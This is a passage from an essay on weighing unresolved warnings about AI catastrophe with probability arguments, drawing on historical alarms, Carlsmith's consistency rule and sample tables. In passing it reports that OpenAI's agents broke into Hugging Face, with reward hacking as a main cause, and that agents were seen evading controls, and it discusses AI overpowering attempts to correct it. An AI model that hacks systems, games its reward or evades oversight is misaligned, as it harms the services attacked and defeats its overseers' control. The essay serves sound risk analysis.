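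*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the most careful case. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI trained by anything like current methods will develop alien goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about training methods should predict something about the systems those methods have already produced, since otherwise no observation could count against it. They do not ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use these systems every day, in situations unlike their training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues add that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

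This argument is better than Emery Hayhurst's defence of leaded petrol because it relies on how much people have used AI, not merely on how many years have passed. But it came eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack more serious than anything on the list of AI misbehaviour that Barnett and colleagues were discussing. Still, they had named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, and OpenAI later gave it as a main cause of the attack.

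### A drug at rising doses

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, had already answered the general argument in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). In his example, a doctor warns a patient that taking 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine again. He decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" should not count as a failed prediction.

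In an example with invented numbers, the doctor starts with five equally likely possibilities. The drug may first become deadly at a dose of up to 100 milligrams, between 100 and 250, between 250 and 500, or between 500 and 1,000, or it may be safe at every dose up to 1,000.

| Next dose | Chance that the drug is deadly by 1,000 mg | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 80% | 20% |
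| 250 mg | 75% | 25% |
| 500 mg | 67% | 33% |
| 1,000 mg | 50% | 50% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the letter in the desk. Three safe doses should make the doctor less sure that the drug is dangerous at all, as the patient says, but the fourth dose is riskier than the first was, as the doctor says.

A run of warnings that weren't followed by harm doesn't show that the next one is baseless, but it is evidence, and its weight depends on how high the doctor said the risk was. If he put the risk at 10 per cent each time and was right, the patient would survive all three doses 73 per cent of the time. If he put it at 90 per cent and was right, the chance of surviving all three would be one in a thousand, so a patient who did survive them should stop trusting his estimates. A long enough safe run is also evidence against low estimates, since a patient who faced a 10 per cent risk thirty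 times would survive every dose only 4 per cent of the time.

The example also assumes that a lethal limit exists, which AI sceptics dispute. Almost any drug is deadly in a large enough amount, so the doctor and patient disagree only about where the limit lies. Nobody has established that AI has such a limit. There is also no equivalent of an animal test or a table of similar drugs to show how long a run of safe models would have to be before it was surprising.

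Few of the people who worried about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations gave a probability. Someone may want models above a threshold tested even if they think disaster is very unlikely. Krishnan's evidence is strong against anyone who thought such models would probably be catastrophic, but weak against people who only wanted them tested.

A warner can also be right about a danger and wrong about its date. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Clark compares forecasting AI to trading shares, where someone may have the right idea about what will happen but little chance of timing it correctly. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks forecasts of human-level AI within two or three years were never plausible. But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he calls for far more work on safety,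 because even ten or twenty years is not long to prepare. He thinks the early alarms did damage by drowning out calmer predictions and making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. A missed date should lower trust in a warner's dates more than it lowers belief in the danger, unless the reasons for expecting the danger were also reasons for expecting it soon.

### A 2023 warning after three and a half years

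Suppose someone warned of a harm from AI in the spring of 2023 and the warning is still open in October 2026. The earlier updating formula for open warnings needs a starting probability, and this example uses 40 per cent. That figure is only an illustration, because records of dusts, fuels and medicines cannot be used to estimate the risk from AI. The next table includes two other starting probabilities to show how much the result depends on that choice. It assumes that official bodies never refute a warning and that, once the harm is possible, a true warning has the same chance of being proven each year.

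| Chance of being true in 2023 | After 3.5 years, median lag 30 years | After 3.5 years, median lag 3 years | After 3.5 years, clock not started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 5% |
| 40% | 38% | 23% | 40% |
| 80% | 79% | 64% | 80% |

The lag for Lucy Deane's asbestos warning was close to thirty years. For medicines launched after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of three years between the first report of harm and withdrawal. Whatever the starting point, three and a half years without proof multiplies the odds that the warning is true by 0.92 if the median lag is thirty years, and by 0.45 if it is three. Two people who began at 5 and 80 per cent will therefore still be far apart.

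Often nobody knows whether the harm described in a warning is possible yet. Suppose a warning started with a 40 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, there was an even chance that the harm became possible in 2023, with a median lag of three years, and an even chance that it is still impossible. Because no harm has appeared, the warning's chance of being true is now 33 per cent. If it is true, the chance that the harm is already possible has fallen from 50 to 31 per cent. The wait has shifted belief towards the version of the warning that is hardest to test, in which the harm is still impossible. Sceptics can fairly call that shift convenient for the warner, but the wait has also made her warning less likely to be true overall.

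### Fast deployment and capability thresholds

Chatbots reached the public much faster than asbestos did, and their makers can keep a record of every conversation. AI harms that are quick and visible, such as fraud or hacking with models already on sale, should therefore come to light quickly. A median lag of three years is more reasonable for these harms than thirty, so the lack of a disaster from the 2023 models is fairly good evidence that they were not disastrous.

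Fast deployment does not speed up a slow harm. If emotional dependence takes ten years to develop, having many people start using chatbots on the same day will not shorten that time. Close monitoring also helps outsiders only if they learn the results, and the public heard nothing of OpenAI's warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face.

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to conclude little from the years so far. They divide the future into a time before AI is strong enough to defeat people who try to change its goals, and a time after. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second. If they are right, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about how more powerful models will behave.

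Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and correct faults. They also say that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

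A middle stage would help only if the important faults appeared during it. A system that behaves well because people could still correct it may look just like one that would behave well anyway, and we cannot tell them apart by counting years of good behaviour. But if a warner who uses this argument would worry more on finding a sign of trouble, she must worry less after looking for it properly and not finding it. Suppose a warning starts with a 40 per cent chance of being true, and an early sign would have appeared by now in 60 per cent of cases if it is true and in 20 per cent if it is false. Seeing the sign raises the warning's chance of being true to 67 per cent, and not seeing it lowers the chance to 25 per cent.

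A warning is easier to score if the warner said beforehand what to look for. In *How prescient was the early AI safety community*, Luke (2026) asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to compare several writings from before 2015 with what had happened by the summer of 2026. In Luke's summary, Yudkowsky's 2006 paper and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* got the shape of the problem mostly right and the shape of the technology mostly wrong. This is weak evidence, since Luke had not checked Claude's assessments and the attack on Hugging Face had prompted the exercise. The split verdict is still plausible, and it means that scorers have to decide whether language models are the machines those writers were warning about before they can say when the time lag began.

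The threshold argument is stronger for warnings about systems much more capable than today's, while the sceptics' argument is stronger for warnings about models already in wide use. Even for the latter, no single model has been in use throughout the three and a half years since 2023. Developers kept replacing their models with more capable ones, much as the patient in Alexander's analogy might keep raising the dose, and the newest have been in use for only months.

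### What the old cases cannot supply

Human extinction would leave no one to record that a warning of it had come true, so the recorded count of such warnings that came true will always be zero, whether the yearly risk was tiny or large. That count therefore cannot be used as a base rate for dismissing these warnings, though it is no reason to believe them either.

Warnings of catastrophes that leave survivors are easier to test. Krishnan cites a 1955 essay in which John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped develop the atomic bomb, predicted that new weapons would make the world dangerously unstable by 1980. Seventy years after the essay, there has been no nuclear war. If the risk of one had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for seventy years would have been only 3 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been 49 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence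 against a 5 per cent annual risk, but it barely helps distinguish a 1 per cent risk from zero. There is no comparably long record for AI systems powerful enough to threaten everyone.

Safeguards can also make warnings harder to score. Krishnan argues that engineers make technology safe while they build it, because otherwise nobody would use it, and Barnett and colleagues say the same of cars and planes. If they are right about AI and it causes little harm, part of the reason will be that people noticed dangers and dealt with them, so some true warnings will look false.

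The Year 2000 bug arose because many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Programmers spent more than a decade correcting them. The new millennium arrived without disaster, and people now cite the episode as a false alarm, but anyone could see the fault in the old code. For AI, comparable evidence would be a test in which a model does serious harm with its safeguards off but not with them on.

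The four main historical cases show that a true warning can stay open for decades, but they don't show how often warnings about slow harms turn out to be true. If people had also issued four false warnings, now forgotten, half of the total would be true, but with 396 false warnings the share would be one in a hundred.

Sceptics' lists have the reverse fault, since sceptics tend to pick warnings that now sound foolish. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 argues that several of these came true by the warners' own standards. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people value memorising less. Most readers today probably think those changes were worth it, but that value judgement doesn't make the predictions false.

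### Expecting to be more worried later

An open warning about a future system can become more credible before anything goes wrong, simply because the system is getting closer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed in 2023 that people became much more worried about AI each time an impressive new model came out, even when they had expected it. He thought many of them, himself included, were making a mistake.

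His argument uses a basic rule of probability. What someone believes now should equal the average of what she might come to believe later, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In one of his examples, a person thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a coming model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if not, at 10 per cent. Her figure today should be

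0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42 per cent.

If she says 10 per cent today because the danger still feels remote, her beliefs contradict one another.

By the same rule, nobody should think it more than 50 per cent likely that their probability estimate will double, or more than 10 per cent likely that it will rise tenfold. This affects people who say they will take a warning seriously once an official body does. If a sceptic sees a 20 per cent chance that an official body will do so within five years, and would then put the danger at 30 per cent, she should already put it at 6 per cent or more.

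Carlsmith broke the rule himself in 2021, when he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent and the chance that the relevant systems would exist by then at 65 per cent. These estimates implied a risk of only about 8 per cent if the systems were built. He realised that he would be more worried than that figure warranted when facing such a system, and he soon more than doubled his 5 per cent estimate.

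The rule applies only to the average, so someone can still expect to become somewhat more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a passenger in a boat on a river. There is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passenger expects to see no sign, and her estimate should then rise to 10 per cent rather than jump to 50.

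Later fear may also be less reliable than earlier calm. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will rate a crash as more likely once she is on board, but that is no reason to raise her estimate at home. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement, and a sceptic could reasonably judge differently. He also warns that someone whose earlier estimate of 1 per cent was a careless guess should correct it rather than try to stay consistent with it. The limits apply equally to people who are nearly certain of disaster, who must think it very unlikely that they will ever become much more hopeful.

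Carlsmith's rule and the formula for open warnings can be used together. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody will build a sufficiently capable system, and a 50 per cent chance of serious harm if they do. The warning then has a 40 per cent chance of coming true. That chance rises to 50 per cent on the day the system goes into use, although nothing has gone wrong. If the median lag from use to harm is three years, the chance falls to 31 per cent after three and a half years without harm. If developers give up before building the system, it falls to zero. So before the system is in use, the chance stays at 40 per cent only while people's expectations about the system stay the same.

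### Entering an open warning in a dataset

A dataset of warnings should record what would make each one true or false, and how much opportunity there has been for that to happen. The 2023 statement on extinction is a hard case because its signatories supplied so little of this information.

| Field | Entry for the 2023 statement on extinction |
|---|---|
| Date | May 2023 |
| Condition | None stated. Scorer's version: systems that could defeat determined human efforts to control them |
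| Time at risk by October 2026 | Little or none, but disputed |
| Expected signs | None stated. Scorer's version: agents evading controls (seen in July 2026), a lasting loss of control (not seen) |
| State | Open |
| Effect of the wait on the odds | Multiply by a figure between 0.45 and 1, probably near 1 |

The last row gives a range that readers can apply to their own starting odds. The lower figure assumes that the clock started in May 2023 and that the median lag is three years, while the upper figure assumes that the clock has not started. The scorer should account for evidence from signs in a separate calculation and mark any sign that somebody added after seeing it, because people can easily misremember having expected an event once it has happened. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face supports the 2023 statement less than it supports the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues,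 which described reward hacking in advance.

The entry should also record whether the warners have withdrawn or changed the claim. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others about why they are still worried. Their persistence means that the original claim still stands and can be scored, but it is not evidence that they are right.

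When some warnings in a set are still open, the share that prove true also needs to be given as a range. Of the eight AI warnings scored earlier, one is vindicated, two are refuted or probably refuted, and five are open, so the share could be anywhere from 13 per cent (1 of 8) to 75 per cent (6 of 8). Dropping the open ones gives 33 per cent, based on only three cases. The eight were hand-picked, so even the range is not a base rate for AI warnings in general. The range will narrow by about 13 points by May 2030 at the latest, when the deadline passes for Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs.
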